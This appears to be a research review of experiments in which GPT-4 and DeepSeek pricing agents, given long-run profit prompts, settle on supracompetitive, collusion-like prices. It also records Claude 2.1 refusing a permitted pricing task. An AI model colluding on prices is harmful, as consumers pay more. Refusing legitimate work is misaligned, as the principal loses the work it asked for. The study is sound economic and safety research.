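# Prompted long-run objectives and collusive pricing by language-model agents

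## Why patience matters for high prices, and how a language model comes to set them

Tacit collusion occurs when firms price above the competitive level without making an agreement or exchanging messages. Each firm keeps its price up because it expects its rivals to respond to a cut by cutting their own prices. Economists developed the theory with human managers in mind, but firms now hand much of their pricing to software, some of which runs on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) list the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, along with Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

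The principal, meaning the person or firm for whom such an agent sets prices, writes its instructions in plain words and may naturally ask it to maximise long-run profit. In simulated markets, agents with a goal like that have settled on supracompetitive prices (prices above the competitive level, whatever the cause) without any instruction to collude. Competition law has mostly targeted secret deals, but two pricing agents that see only each other's posted prices never meet to make one. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) opens with an example of such a meeting, in which two widget merchants plan a joint price rise in a tavern, decide not to risk breaking the law, and go on competing.

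The words "in the long run" matter because, in the theory of repeated games, collusion depends on patience. A firm that cares only about this period's profit has no reason to fear a price war in the next. An instruction to look further ahead might therefore make the agent patient, and so make collusion possible where it was not before.

### The temptation to undercut

Suppose two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time. If both charge a high price, either could earn more by charging somewhat less, because the customers it won from its rival would more than make up for the lower margin on each unit. At the competitive price, which economists call the Bertrand-Nash price, neither firm can earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. The joint-monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose, is higher. Both firms earn more at that price,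 but if they set prices only once, each could earn still more by undercutting the other.

The pricing experiments with language models mostly share one test market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used for an earlier kind of pricing program. Demand follows a logit formula, a standard way of describing how customers divide themselves among products:

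$$q_1=\frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here *q*₁ is the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices, *a* is the quality of the products, and *a*₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the two products seem to customers. With μ near zero, a tiny price cut would win the whole market, while at the usual test value of 0.25, customers switch gradually as the price gap grows. The other usual values are *a* = 2, *a*₀ = 0 and a cost of 1 per unit, so firm 1 earns (*p*₁ − 1) × *q*₁ each period.

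A firm that takes its rival's price as fixed maximises its profit where *p* − 1 = 0.25/(1 − *q*). When both firms satisfy this condition, the price is 1.47, and each firm serves 47 per cent of potential customers and earns 0.2229. A single owner of both firms would also account for the customers each product takes from the other, which changes the condition to *p* − 1 = 0.25/(1 − 2*q*) and raises the price to 1.92. Each firm's share of potential customers falls to 36 per cent, but its profit rises to 0.3375.

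If one firm cheats while its rival stays at 1.92, the cheat's best single-period price is about 1.66. This raises its share to 62 per cent and its profit by 22 per cent, to 0.4117. The rival earns 0.20, less than it would under open competition.

### What the threat of later low prices can do

In a market that opens repeatedly, a firm's discount factor, written δ, is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's. Profit two periods away has weight δ², and so on. δ can represent an interest rate (a δ of 0.95 corresponds to a little over 5 per cent per period) or the chance that there will be a next period. A firm is patient if its δ is near 1 and myopic if its δ is 0.

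Suppose that both firms start at a high target price and that, after any undercut, both charge the competitive price for ever. Economists call this rule a grim trigger. Write *C* for a firm's profit per period at the target price, *D* for its profit in the one period when it undercuts, and *N* for its profit at the competitive price. Staying at the target is worth *C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* and so on, which sums to *C*/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth *D* now and *N* in every later period. Staying pays at least as well when

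$$\frac{C}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;D+\frac{\delta N}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta\;\ge\;\frac{D-C}{D-N}.$$

The fraction on the right is the critical discount factor. For the joint-monopoly price in the test market it is (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39, which agrees with the "about 40 percent" that Calvano and colleagues report. Lower targets need less patience, because there is less to gain by undercutting them:

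| Target price | Profit per firm at target (*C*) | Best undercut | Undercutter's profit (*D*) | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.2725 | 1.53 | 0.2777 | 0.10 |
| 1.80 | 0.3266 | 1.61 | 0.3636 | 0.26 |
| 1.92 (joint monopoly) | 0.3375 | 1.66 | 0.4117 | 0.39 |

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same formula in a model with simpler demand and prove that the threshold rises with the target price. Both firms must be patient enough to meet the threshold, so one impatient firm is enough to end the collusion. In their model, a firm that cheats can only cut its price to the competitive level, which is lower than the most profitable price for cheating. In the test market, that restriction would lower the threshold for joint monopoly to about 0.21.

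These thresholds are low. A shop that reprices every day and borrows at 10 per cent a year has a daily discount factor above 0.999. Even at 0.95, the much lower value usually used in the experiments, the loss from permanent punishment is nearly thirty times the one-off gain from cheating on the joint-monopoly price. Milder punishment raises the threshold, but firms can still meet it. If the firms return to the high price after one period at the competitive price, the threshold for joint monopoly is about 0.65, and with two periods of punishment it is about 0.45.

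The general result behind this arithmetic is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove a strong version for players who discount the future. If two sufficiently patient players meet in an infinitely repeated game, any feasible outcome can arise in equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it. They also restate an older, simpler version by the economist James Friedman, in which players respond to a deviation by returning to the one-shot equilibrium forever, as in the calculation above. The theorem permits high prices but does not predict them, since two perfectly patient firms that charge 1.47 in every period are also in equilibrium. It also requires that the game have no known last period. If both firms know which period is the last, neither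 has a reason to keep its price high in that period, so neither has a reason to do so in the one before, and so on back to the first. People don't follow this reasoning so strictly, and Fudenberg and Maskin grant that cooperation is a likely outcome in long but finite games.

### A number in the code, a phrase in the prompt

Calvano and colleagues studied pricing programs that use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of last period's two prices and its own possible price now. With 15 prices to choose from, that makes 3,375 entries, each an estimate of the total discounted profit that follows from the choice. After every period the program revises the entry it has just used:

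new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit received + δ × best entry for the new situation)

The learning rate α controls how quickly new experience replaces the old estimate. The δ in this line represents patience, and a researcher can change it by typing a different number.

Calvano and colleagues varied δ and measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is joint monopoly. With δ at 0.95, the programs reached about 0.85. Profit fell as δ fell, reaching 0.16 at a δ of 0.35, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest permitted price could explain about 0.12 of that. Below 0.35 profit rose slightly again, contrary to theory. Calvano and colleagues suspect that δ also affects how quickly the table absorbs new information, so that even where patience is a number in the code, changing it changes something else too. They then forced one program to cut its price.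 Its rival cut in return, and both prices rose back over the next several periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. They base their claim of collusion more on this response than on the high prices.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion*, first circulated in 2022, that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. The objection has force because the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, while a firm with a δ of 0.95 gives profit 200 periods away less than 1/25,000 of the weight it gives profit today.

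Language models do not have this handicap, because they are already trained. But they have no δ. Their makers train them first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, and no single number in the trained model is the weight on next period's profit. The principal can ask for long-run profit only in words. Those words could raise prices in several ways. The model might give later profit more weight, as a patient firm does. It might repeat what business writing tends to recommend for long-run profit, such as staying out of price wars. Or it might find a price that looks good enough and stop experimenting. A chart of prices could look the same in all three cases.

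Fish and colleagues built the agent that later studies have largely kept. In each period, a program assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The prompt starts with the goal, followed by the cost per unit and a statement that no customer would pay more than a certain amount (2.34 times the joint-monopoly price), which discourages absurdly high prices. It then includes two short files that the model wrote in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights, and a record of up to 100 past periods with the agent's own price, sales and profit and its rival's price. The model writes down its observations, rewrites both files and sets a price. A separate program calculates both firms' sales from the demand formula and adds the results to each agent's record. A run lasts 300 periods.

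The files matter because each call to the model starts with no memory beyond what the prompt contains. Fish and colleagues tested this with an agent that had no competitors. It found the right price in all 12 runs when it could read its old files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both files between periods.

The agents lack much of the information a player in the textbook game has. They never see the demand formula, they do not know that the rival is a program, and the prompt gives no final period, so they cannot reason backwards from a known end. They can communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues multiply the currency by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, since a language model, unlike a Q-learning table, may react to the size of the numbers. The researchers vary only the opening lines of the prompt between treatments, and their main comparison is between two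 wordings that share the same long-run goal.

Keppo and colleagues use the same loop with an open model from DeepSeek and state a numerical discount factor in the prompt. Each run lasts up to 1,000 periods but stops early if the two prices stay within 5 per cent of each other for 100 consecutive periods.

### Four tests of installed patience

Keppo and colleagues argue that why prices are high does not matter for consumers, since high prices hurt them whatever happens inside the model. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, reply in effect that the cause matters for the remedy, because an enforced cartel and prices that stay high because agents misread their market call for different responses. Tran and Yu have the stronger argument when it comes to the wording of instructions. A principal who deletes "in the long run" hoping to lower prices is assuming that the phrase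 works by making the agent weigh the future. If the agent has instead misjudged demand, the edit may do nothing.

If an instruction has made an agent patient in the economist's sense, its prices should rise when the principal asks for long-run profit and fall when the principal asks for profit now. This is the most obvious of several predictions and the easiest to test, but it is also the easiest for an agent to satisfy without being patient. An agent that has learned to associate "long run" with "stable prices", for example, would pass without weighing profit in one period against profit in another.

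Prices should also change with δ in the direction and by the amount that discounting predicts. At a δ of 0, the price should be 1.47. As δ rises from 0 to 0.39, the highest price that a grim trigger can sustain rises from 1.47 to 1.92. It stays there at higher values, so raising δ from 0.5 to 0.95 does not change the maximum. Different descriptions of the same patience should produce the same prices. For a firm that does not otherwise discount, a 5 per cent chance in each period that the market closes for good is equivalent to a δ of 0.95. If the last period is known, however distant it is, strict theory predicts the competitive price throughout. It would be unfair to expect an agent to match these figures to the second decimal, because the theory gives a maximum price and does not predict how far below it the agent will settle. The Q-learning programs, whose δ was known, began to lose profit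 while δ was still well above 0.39, perhaps partly because their punishments were short and fairly mild.

The third test concerns undercutting. Patient firms sustain high prices by threatening to punish price cuts, so an agent should either punish a rival's cut or pass up a profitable cut of its own for fear of punishment. Only that restraint is evidence of patience. An agent that copies its rival's last price can punish effectively without giving the future any weight, and an agent that holds back for fear of punishment may never punish anyone. Even a myopic firm lowers its price when its rival does, because its best price for that period has fallen. Tran and Yu calculate that in the test market such a firm follows between 29 and 44 per cent of a rival's cut, depending on the prices and the size of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment. Ordinary price records seldom contain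 a cut followed by punishment, because an effective threat deters the cut. Researchers therefore use a forced-deviation test, in which they copy a running simulation, make one agent cut its price in the copy, and compare the rival's behaviour in the copy and the original.

Finally, the effect should carry over to other choices between now and later. A discount factor applies to any stream of profit, so if the instruction has really given the agent one, it should also affect whether the agent pays for advertising that brings in customers next year, or takes 100 dollars today over 110 in a month. If the instruction changes prices but not these choices, the simpler description is that the agent has adopted a way of pricing. The agent's choices must be compared with those of the same model under a neutral prompt, because a model may lean towards patience or impatience before anyone gives it a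 goal.

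## Two wordings of a profit goal, tested on GPT-4

Fish and colleagues first published their main experiment in 2024, and the current version of the paper is from August 2026. In the experiment, two agents running on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, compete in the standard test market. The researchers wrote two versions of the principal's instructions, both with long-run profit as the goal, and compared the resulting prices.

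The researchers chose GPT-4 after a trial with a single seller. Five models received a short instruction to maximise the user's profit "in the long run", and each set prices in three runs of 300 periods. GPT-4 settled on the profit-maximising price in all three, and it earned 99 per cent of the highest possible profit in 96 per cent of the periods after the hundredth. No other model settled on that price in any run. Llama 2 failed to fill in the answer template, and Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once on the grounds that its advice could manipulate prices. The trial matters for the main experiment because an agent that cannot find the best price on its own might charge too much in competition by mistake. GPT-4's success makes that less likely, although a market is harder to learn when a rival's price keeps changing.

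### The same goal with two different endings

Fish and colleagues ran 21 duopolies for each wording, seven at each of the three currency scales. Both agents in a run had the same wording, and neither could see the demand formula or contact the other except through its prices. GPT-4 ran at its default level of randomness, so two runs with identical settings could end differently. The researchers averaged each run's prices over periods 251 to 300, which leaves out the early experimenting, and divided the result by the currency scale.

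Each wording is the full instruction from the single-seller trial followed by a sentence or two. The table compares the profit prompt (P1) with the undercutting prompt (P2).

| Part of the instruction | Profit prompt (P1) | Undercutting prompt (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| Top priority | The user's profit "in the long run" | Same words |
| Exploration | "explore many different pricing strategies" | Same words |
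| Limits on exploration | No "actions which undermine profitability" | "possibly risky or aggressive options" allowed, to gather data |
| Reminder | The "primary goal of maximizing profit" | A price below the competitor's usually sells more |
| When to settle | No condition | Only when confident that a strategy earns the most |

Neither version mentions collusion, retaliation or cooperation with the competitor.

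### Higher prices under the profit prompt

Prices and profits ended above the competitive level under both wordings. With the prompt that draws attention to undercutting, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price of 1.92. Average profit per firm was 28.6 for every hundred potential customers, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.75 under joint monopoly.

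Prices under the profit prompt were substantially higher, and in some runs they exceeded the joint-monopoly price. Fish and colleagues compared the two groups with Welch's t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the wording made no difference. They used only one firm from each run, because the two firms in a run respond to each other and so are not independent. The p-value for prices is below 0.00001. Profits were also higher, close to the joint-monopoly level. The p-value for this difference is below 0.05 in the current version of the paper and below 0.001 in the 2024 version.

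Profits came close to the maximum even though some prices were above the profit-maximising 1.92, because the profit curve is nearly flat at the top. If both firms charge 2.00, each earns 0.333 per potential customer, only about 1 per cent less than at 1.92. But the high prices are evidence against skilful collusion. At 2.00, a firm that undercuts its rival can raise its profit for one period by 31 per cent, compared with 22 per cent at 1.92, and the critical discount factor rises from 0.39 to 0.48. Firms must therefore be more patient to sustain a price of 2.00, even though it earns them slightly less, so a well-informed cartel would not choose it. Agents that had misjudged demand, or had stopped experimenting at a price that looked good, could easily end up there, because the mistake reduces their profit too little to be obvious.

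The difference between the wordings held when Fish and colleagues made demand noisy. In each period they drew the appeal of buying nothing at random from three values, which moves sales at the joint-monopoly price up or down by about 5 per cent. They also added a sentence telling the agents that market conditions keep changing. In 21 new runs per wording, prices were again above the competitive level under both wordings and higher under the profit prompt (p below 0.001). The test was fairly mild, because in theory noise undermines collusion mainly when a firm cannot tell a rival's secret price cut from a market-wide fall in demand, and these agents always saw the rival's price.

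In another check, one firm sold a better product (a quality of 2.75 against 2). That firm charged more and earned more, and both firms' prices stayed above competitive levels. With only 12 runs per wording, the evidence for a gap between the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt was weaker (p below 0.10 at each quality level).

### What the comparison isolates

The model, the market and the rest of the prompt were the same in both treatments, so the wording of the opening lines must have caused the difference in prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) later found a difference in the same direction with a DeepSeek model.

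It is much less clear that we can learn anything about patience from the experiment. Both prompts include the words "in the long run", in the same sentence and with the same emphasis, so the stated horizon does not vary. If the profit prompt made GPT-4 more patient than the undercutting prompt did, something other than the stated horizon was responsible. Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, do vary the horizon, comparing patient agents with myopic ones.

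Fish and colleagues say that the profit prompt reiterates the importance of long-run profit, while the undercutting prompt refers to quantities sold and to undercutting. This description is fair but easy to read too much into, because the sentence that the profit prompt adds mentions the goal of maximising profit without referring to time. A reader can take it to mean long-run profit only because the previous sentence does. Garra similarly says that the profit prompt reinforces long-run profitability. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), who reused the two wordings in their own experiments in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, describe the text more accurately. They say that the two prompts share a profit-oriented base and differ only in the instruction about exploration, which protects profit in one case and hints at undercutting in the other.

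The description by Fish and colleagues can support a link between higher prices and repeating a profit goal instead of suggesting risks and price cuts. It doesn't show that a longer horizon raises prices, because neither group of agents had a shorter one. Fish and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models are too opaque for anyone to determine the mechanism behind the higher prices with certainty.

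The prompts also differ in their instructions about exploration, and experimenting with prices is a kind of investment. A firm that tries an unusual price may lose money this week, but it learns something about demand that it can use for as long as it stays in business, so the experiment is worth more to a more patient firm. The undercutting prompt permits risky experiments to gather data and tells the agent not to settle too early. The profit prompt warns against actions that undermine profitability, without specifying whether a loss this week counts. An agent that took this warning literally would avoid the temporary losses that a patient firm should accept. In this respect the undercutting prompt fits a long-run objective better, even though it led to lower prices.

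Less experimentation could also raise prices, even if the agents ignore the future. An agent that starts with a high price and avoids anything that might reduce its profit will rarely discover that a lower price would win customers from its rival. If both agents behave this way, both prices stay high, and the final 50 periods look like successful collusion. But agents with the profit prompt wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars, which suggests that reduced experimentation is not the whole explanation.

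Theory also doesn't require a difference in patience to explain the result, because a discount factor sets only the highest price that firms can sustain. For example, two pairs of firms with the same discount factor of 0.9 could settle at different prices, one at 1.69 and the other at 1.92. Under a grim trigger, sustaining 1.69 requires a discount factor of only about 0.17. A hint in the instructions might well affect which price a pair reaches.

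Some simple additions to the design would help separate these explanations. Fish and colleagues used the shared opening alone only in the single-seller trial. Using it alone in a duopoly would show whether the profit prompt raises prices, the undercutting prompt lowers them, or both. Removing "in the long run" from one group's instructions would directly test the effect of the time horizon. Adding only the undercutting reminder to the profit prompt would show how much that clause matters.

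### Knowing a fact and having it in the prompt

One possible explanation is that the undercutting prompt gave its agents information that the others lacked. This was plausible because Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found that Q-learning programs reach quite different prices if they are built to account for lower prices selling more. To test it, Fish and colleagues set up new agents with each wording, without any market record or notes, and asked whether pricing below the competitor typically leads to more product sold. They asked each kind of agent 20 times, and every answer was yes.

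This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that agents with the profit prompt priced high because they did not know how demand works. Attention could still have had an effect. A yes-or-no question reminds the agent that a lower price brings extra sales, and the undercutting prompt does so 300 times in every run. An agent with the profit prompt has to recall this without a reminder while it decides on a price. The undercutting prompt also doesn't mention that a lower price reduces the margin on each unit.

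Fish and colleagues ran a second experiment, on auctions, in which the contrast between wordings is cleaner. Two agents bid for an item that is worth the same known amount to both. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, and ties are settled at random. After each round, the winner learns how low it could have bid and still won, and the loser learns the winning bid. In a single auction, both would bid the item's full value in equilibrium and make no profit. Over many rounds, they could instead both bid very little and each win half the time, for an average profit of nearly half the item's value each. Low bids here correspond to high prices in the pricing market.

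Both auction wordings include the long-run goal, the permission to take risks and the advice against settling too early. They differ only in one clause, an instruction to keep in mind either that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when the agent wins, or that higher bids are more likely to win. Fish and colleagues pointed out in a 2025 talk that both facts are true under either wording, and that the wording changes only which one the prompt mentions.

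In 12 runs of each version, agents reminded of lower payments often bid far below the item's value and earned an average profit of 0.115 times that value. Agents reminded of their chances of winning bid almost the full value and earned an average of 0.006 times the value (p below 0.01 for the difference in profit). The first group's profit was still far below the maximum of about 0.5, so this was partial collusion at most. A single true and obvious clause changed profit by a factor of nearly 20, with the horizon and the advice on exploration held fixed.

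The auction result makes it plausible that the undercutting reminder alone accounts for much of the gap between the two pricing prompts. It does not prove this, because a slightly higher bid in an auction wins the entire item, whereas a slightly lower price wins only some of the customers. The auction experiment also lacks a neutral wording, so it cannot show whether one clause encouraged low bids or the other discouraged them.

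### When the rival cannot be taught a lesson

In the 2024 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues also report a smaller experiment that bears on patience, though they present it only as a robustness check. They matched a GPT-4 agent against a Q-learning program of the kind Calvano and colleagues used. A 300-period run is far too short for such a program to learn, so it picks its prices almost at random.

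The rival program's next price hardly depends on what the agent has done, so the agent cannot deter price cuts or reward price increases. A patient firm and a myopic firm that understood this would therefore choose the same price. Yet the agent with the profit prompt charged more than the agent with the undercutting prompt (p < 0.05, with 12 runs for each).

The wording therefore seems to have part of its effect even where a threat of punishment could not support high prices. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the agents did not know that their rival was choosing at random. An agent with the profit prompt may have kept its price up in the mistaken hope that the rival would follow, much as a patient agent would if it were wrong about its rival. Still, the result suggests a change in the agent's general approach to pricing more than a change in its discount factor.

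Bichler and colleagues kept the profit prompt fixed and instead changed what else the agent sees. They used a Gemini model in the same test market, with five runs for each set-up, and measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the joint-monopoly price. With the usual market record, the average in each run was between 0.92 and 1.01. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the figure, as did replacing the period-by-period record with a summary of how each price had performed. The figure fell to 0.13 when they made both changes and also had the model choose a probability for each price once every 50 periods, instead of a single price every period.

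A long-run profit goal is therefore not enough to produce high prices, even in the wording that produced the highest prices with GPT-4. But these results do not show that the agents were impatient, because patient firms also find it hard to collude if they cannot see each other's prices and so cannot tell when to punish. A summary that removes the order of events causes a similar problem, because it no longer shows the agent what its rival did after a price cut. Bichler and colleagues add that single runs varied widely when they changed the agents' information, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

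### One firm with each wording

So far, both firms' language models have had the same instructions in each pricing experiment. That could happen in practice if many sellers copy one template. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT Store, announced in January 2024 for sharing customised versions of ChatGPT, already offered several that help with pricing. But competitors usually write their instructions separately, so the researchers also ran 21 duopolies in which one firm used the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt.

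Both firms still charged supracompetitive prices and earned supracompetitive profits. The firm with the profit prompt charged more than its rival (p below 0.05), and the firm with the undercutting prompt earned more (p below 0.0001), as expected when a firm prices somewhat below a high-priced competitor. The undercutting firm's price was also closer to the one that would maximise its profit in a single period. The agent with the profit prompt responded to its rival's lower prices by charging less than agents with the same prompt had charged against each other (p below 0.001).

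On this evidence, a firm choosing its prompt independently of its rival would prefer the undercutting prompt if it only wants its agent to beat the competitor. If it cares about its own profit, it needs to compare what each prompt would earn against the same rival, say one using the profit prompt. With the undercutting prompt, the firm could earn more than its rival and still earn less than it would have if both had kept their prices high.

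Whether the switch pays depends on how far the rival's price falls. In the test market, a firm can earn more than its joint-monopoly profit by undercutting as long as its rival charges more than about 1.74. Below that price, even the best reply earns less. The gain from undercutting would be large if the rival stayed at 1.92, but the agents with the profit prompt did lower their prices when they faced an undercutter. In the mixed pairs, the undercutting firm earned more than its rival, but this does not show whether it gained by switching.

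If a firm earns more by using the undercutting prompt while its rival uses the profit prompt, firms face the same kind of temptation in choosing prompts as in choosing prices. If both used the undercutting prompt, each would earn 28.6 per hundred customers, as pairs with that prompt did, instead of close to 33.75. This temptation would give consumers more reason to worry about a shared template, or a single supplier that writes the prompts for competing sellers, than about firms that choose their wording separately.

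## How the wording changed what the agents wrote about price wars

If the profit prompt raises prices by making an agent consider later periods, the agent's writing should show some sign of it. The GPT-4 agents in the main experiment wrote a new plan before setting each price, so the 42 duopoly runs produced 25,200 plans. Fish and colleagues searched these plans for evidence that the agents kept prices up because they feared retaliation, which would be evidence of patience in a way that high prices alone are not.

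A written plan may still be a poor guide to why a model chose its price. Language models sometimes give reasons that had no influence on their answers, and Fish and colleagues cite several studies of this. So besides reading the plans, they rewrote some of them to see whether the prices changed.

### Rare mentions of price wars

The researchers split the plans into 88,419 sentences, counting each item in a list as a sentence. Only 239 of these, about one in 370, contain the phrase "price war" or "pricing war". Agents with the profit prompt wrote 59.8 per cent of the 239, although they wrote slightly under half of all sentences.

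An agent could also mention a price war because it plans to start one, so Fish and colleagues used sentence embeddings to distinguish sentences about avoiding a price war from sentences about starting one. A separate language model converts each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers averaged the lists for four sentences about avoiding a price war, did the same for four about starting one, and checked which average each of the 239 sentences was closer to. Of these, 221 were closer to avoiding a price war, and 60.4 per cent of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt. The method also sorted all 14 sentences in a validation test correctly, but the test was easy because eight of them were the sentences used to calculate the two averages.

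The two groups of GPT-4 agents differed in how often they mentioned price wars, but hardly at all in their attitude to them. Under either wording, more than nine in ten mentions were closer to avoidance. The difference in frequency also rests on less evidence than 239 sentences might suggest, because some may be repeats. The prompt includes a warning that each new plan overwrites the old one and advice to carry important points over, so one agent could repeat the same sentence for many periods, and each repetition would count.

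Garra repeated the count with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found 1,610 mentions in the same number of runs. Agents with the profit prompt wrote 73.5 per cent of the sentences classified as avoiding a price war, while agents with the undercutting prompt wrote 69.7 per cent of those classified as starting one. Many of the sentences classified as starting a price war discuss an aggressive response or preparations for a price war without recommending one. Even so, this is better evidence than the earlier count that the wording affects what agents write about price wars, because it draws on many more sentences and the agents' attitudes also differed by prompt.

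### Twenty themes in the plans

Fish and colleagues also used the same embeddings to sort all 88,419 sentences by theme. A standard clustering program divided the sentences into 20 groups, each containing 2.5 to 9.1 per cent of the total. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then summarised the ten most typical sentences in each group in about four words.

Agents with the undercutting prompt generally wrote more about exploring and undercutting, while agents with the profit prompt wrote more about holding prices steady and reacting to the competitor. The theme most characteristic of the undercutting prompt was continuing to undercut the competitor, and the one most characteristic of the profit prompt was keeping the price within a range that had been profitable. In Garra's runs, the theme most characteristic of the profit prompt was cooperative pricing and stability, which was almost nine times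 as common under that prompt as under the other.

Some of these differences may just echo the instructions. For example, one agent with the undercutting prompt planned some aggressive undercutting to collect more data, much as the prompt suggests. The sentences about price wars are more informative because neither prompt mentions price wars.

Other sentences look like general business advice. One of the 20 themes is reducing production costs, which the agents could not do, and one agent planned to consult a production team that did not exist in the simulation. The agents' warnings against price wars might also be general advice, rather than the result of working out what a price war would cost.

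The main theme in what agents wrote under the profit prompt is also about the past. In a typical sentence, an agent proposes keeping the price between 2.00 and 2.10 because that range has been the most profitable so far. A firm with no interest in future profit could follow the same plan. The theme therefore fits agents that stopped experimenting at a satisfactory price at least as well as it fits agents that had become patient.

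### Prices that follow the rival's

The researchers then looked for retaliation in the prices. If an agent punishes cuts and rewards increases, its price should tend to follow its rival's price from the period before. They fitted this equation to the data for each wording:

price now = constant + *b* × own last price + *c* × rival's last price

The constant differs for each firm in each run, so the equation describes movements around a firm's usual price and leaves out differences between high-price and low-price runs. Each wording has 2,100 observations from periods 101 to 300, when every agent could see a full 100 periods of history. Garra fitted the same equation to the DeepSeek runs.

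| Agents | Own last price (*b*) | Rival's last price (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting prompt | 0.829 | 0.165 |

If the rival of a GPT-4 agent with the profit prompt cuts its price by 0.10 for one period and then restores it, the agent's next price will be about 0.01 lower, according to the equation. Nearly half of that reduction will remain in the following period, and the reductions will total about 0.02 over all periods after the cut. With the undercutting prompt, they total only 0.003. Fish and colleagues conclude that agents with the profit prompt reward and punish their rivals more strongly and for longer.

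The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The coefficient of 0.103 has a standard error of 0.046, and the gap between the two wordings is about 1.7 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about one time in eleven. In the DeepSeek runs, the gap is about as large and as uncertain but in the opposite direction, as the agents with the undercutting prompt followed their rivals more closely even though they charged less. The undercutting prompt also had the larger rival coefficient in periods 2 to 150 (0.526, compared with 0.329 for the profit prompt). This counts against Garra's suspicion that the DeepSeek agents had settled on their prices so early that the later periods contained little movement to explain.

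The wording associated with higher prices was not consistently associated with a stronger response to the rival across the two models. A positive coefficient also does not establish punishment, since Tran and Yu found a coefficient of 0.21 for an agent whose goal covered only the current period.

### Replacing an agent's plan

These comparisons cannot show whether the plans affect prices or merely accompany them. To find out, Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation, which relies on being able to rewind a simulation.

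The researchers first chose three sentences from plans written under the profit prompt, taking those closest in meaning to avoiding a price war and leaving out any that made no sense on their own. In one, the agent advised protecting profit margins by not constantly undercutting the competitor, which risked a price war. The researchers then rewound a finished run to just before an agent set its price and replaced its entire plan with one of the three sentences. They also deleted its insights, which might have contradicted the new plan, but left the instructions and market record unchanged. GPT-4 then chose a price, which the researchers compared with the price the agent had charged in the same period of the original run.

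They repeated this for each of the three sentences, both agents in all 42 runs, and each period from 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 new prices. On average, the new prices were 0.039 higher than the originals (p < 0.0001). The joint-monopoly price is 0.92 above cost, so the increase is about 4 per cent of the monopoly markup, though the paper gives approximately 5 per cent.

A mirror experiment used four implanted sentences from the undercutting theme, two written under each prompt. The 4,032 new prices were on average 0.038 lower than the originals (p < 0.0001). The table shows the average change in price for each experiment and, in the last row, the difference between the two.

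| Implanted plan | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |
| Difference | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.077 |

The second experiment helps with a weakness in the first, where implantation also removes whatever the agent had written before. Fish and colleagues print an example prompt for period 10 from an agent with similar instructions. The agent plans to price a little below its competitor, and its insights file records that doing so earns the most. If both notes disappear, the agent might raise its price whatever the new plan contains. In the single-seller market, 11 or 12 of 12 runs reached the right price when agents lost one of their two files, but agents did much worse when they lost both. Implantation comes close to removing both, since the new plan contains nothing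 the agent has learned about its market.

The undercutting experiment used the same deletions and market records, but prices fell, so deletion cannot explain both results. Comparing the two experiments also cancels out the effect of deletion, which makes the difference of 0.077 the most reliable figure in the table.

It is less clear how to divide the 0.077 between the two kinds of plan. If, for example, deleting the notes alone raised prices by 0.03, then the sentences about price wars added only about 0.01, and the undercutting sentences lowered prices by nearly 0.07. Implanting a neutral sentence, such as a plan to keep monitoring sales, would have shown how much each contributed.

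The p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers got the 3,024 new prices by using each of only 1,008 original prices three times, and those original prices all come from 42 runs. Prices from neighbouring periods of the same run are also likely to resemble each other. Still, the average price moved in the expected direction in both experiments and under both wordings, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

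### Advice about prices and reasons for it

The implantation experiments are good evidence that the content of a plan affects the next price, but much weaker evidence that thinking about the future does. Each of the three sentences about price wars advises against drastic price cuts or constant undercutting and gives the risk of a price war as the reason. A patient agent might respond to the reason, because it cares about the profit it would lose later. But a myopic agent that follows its own written plan would also charge more after reading the advice.

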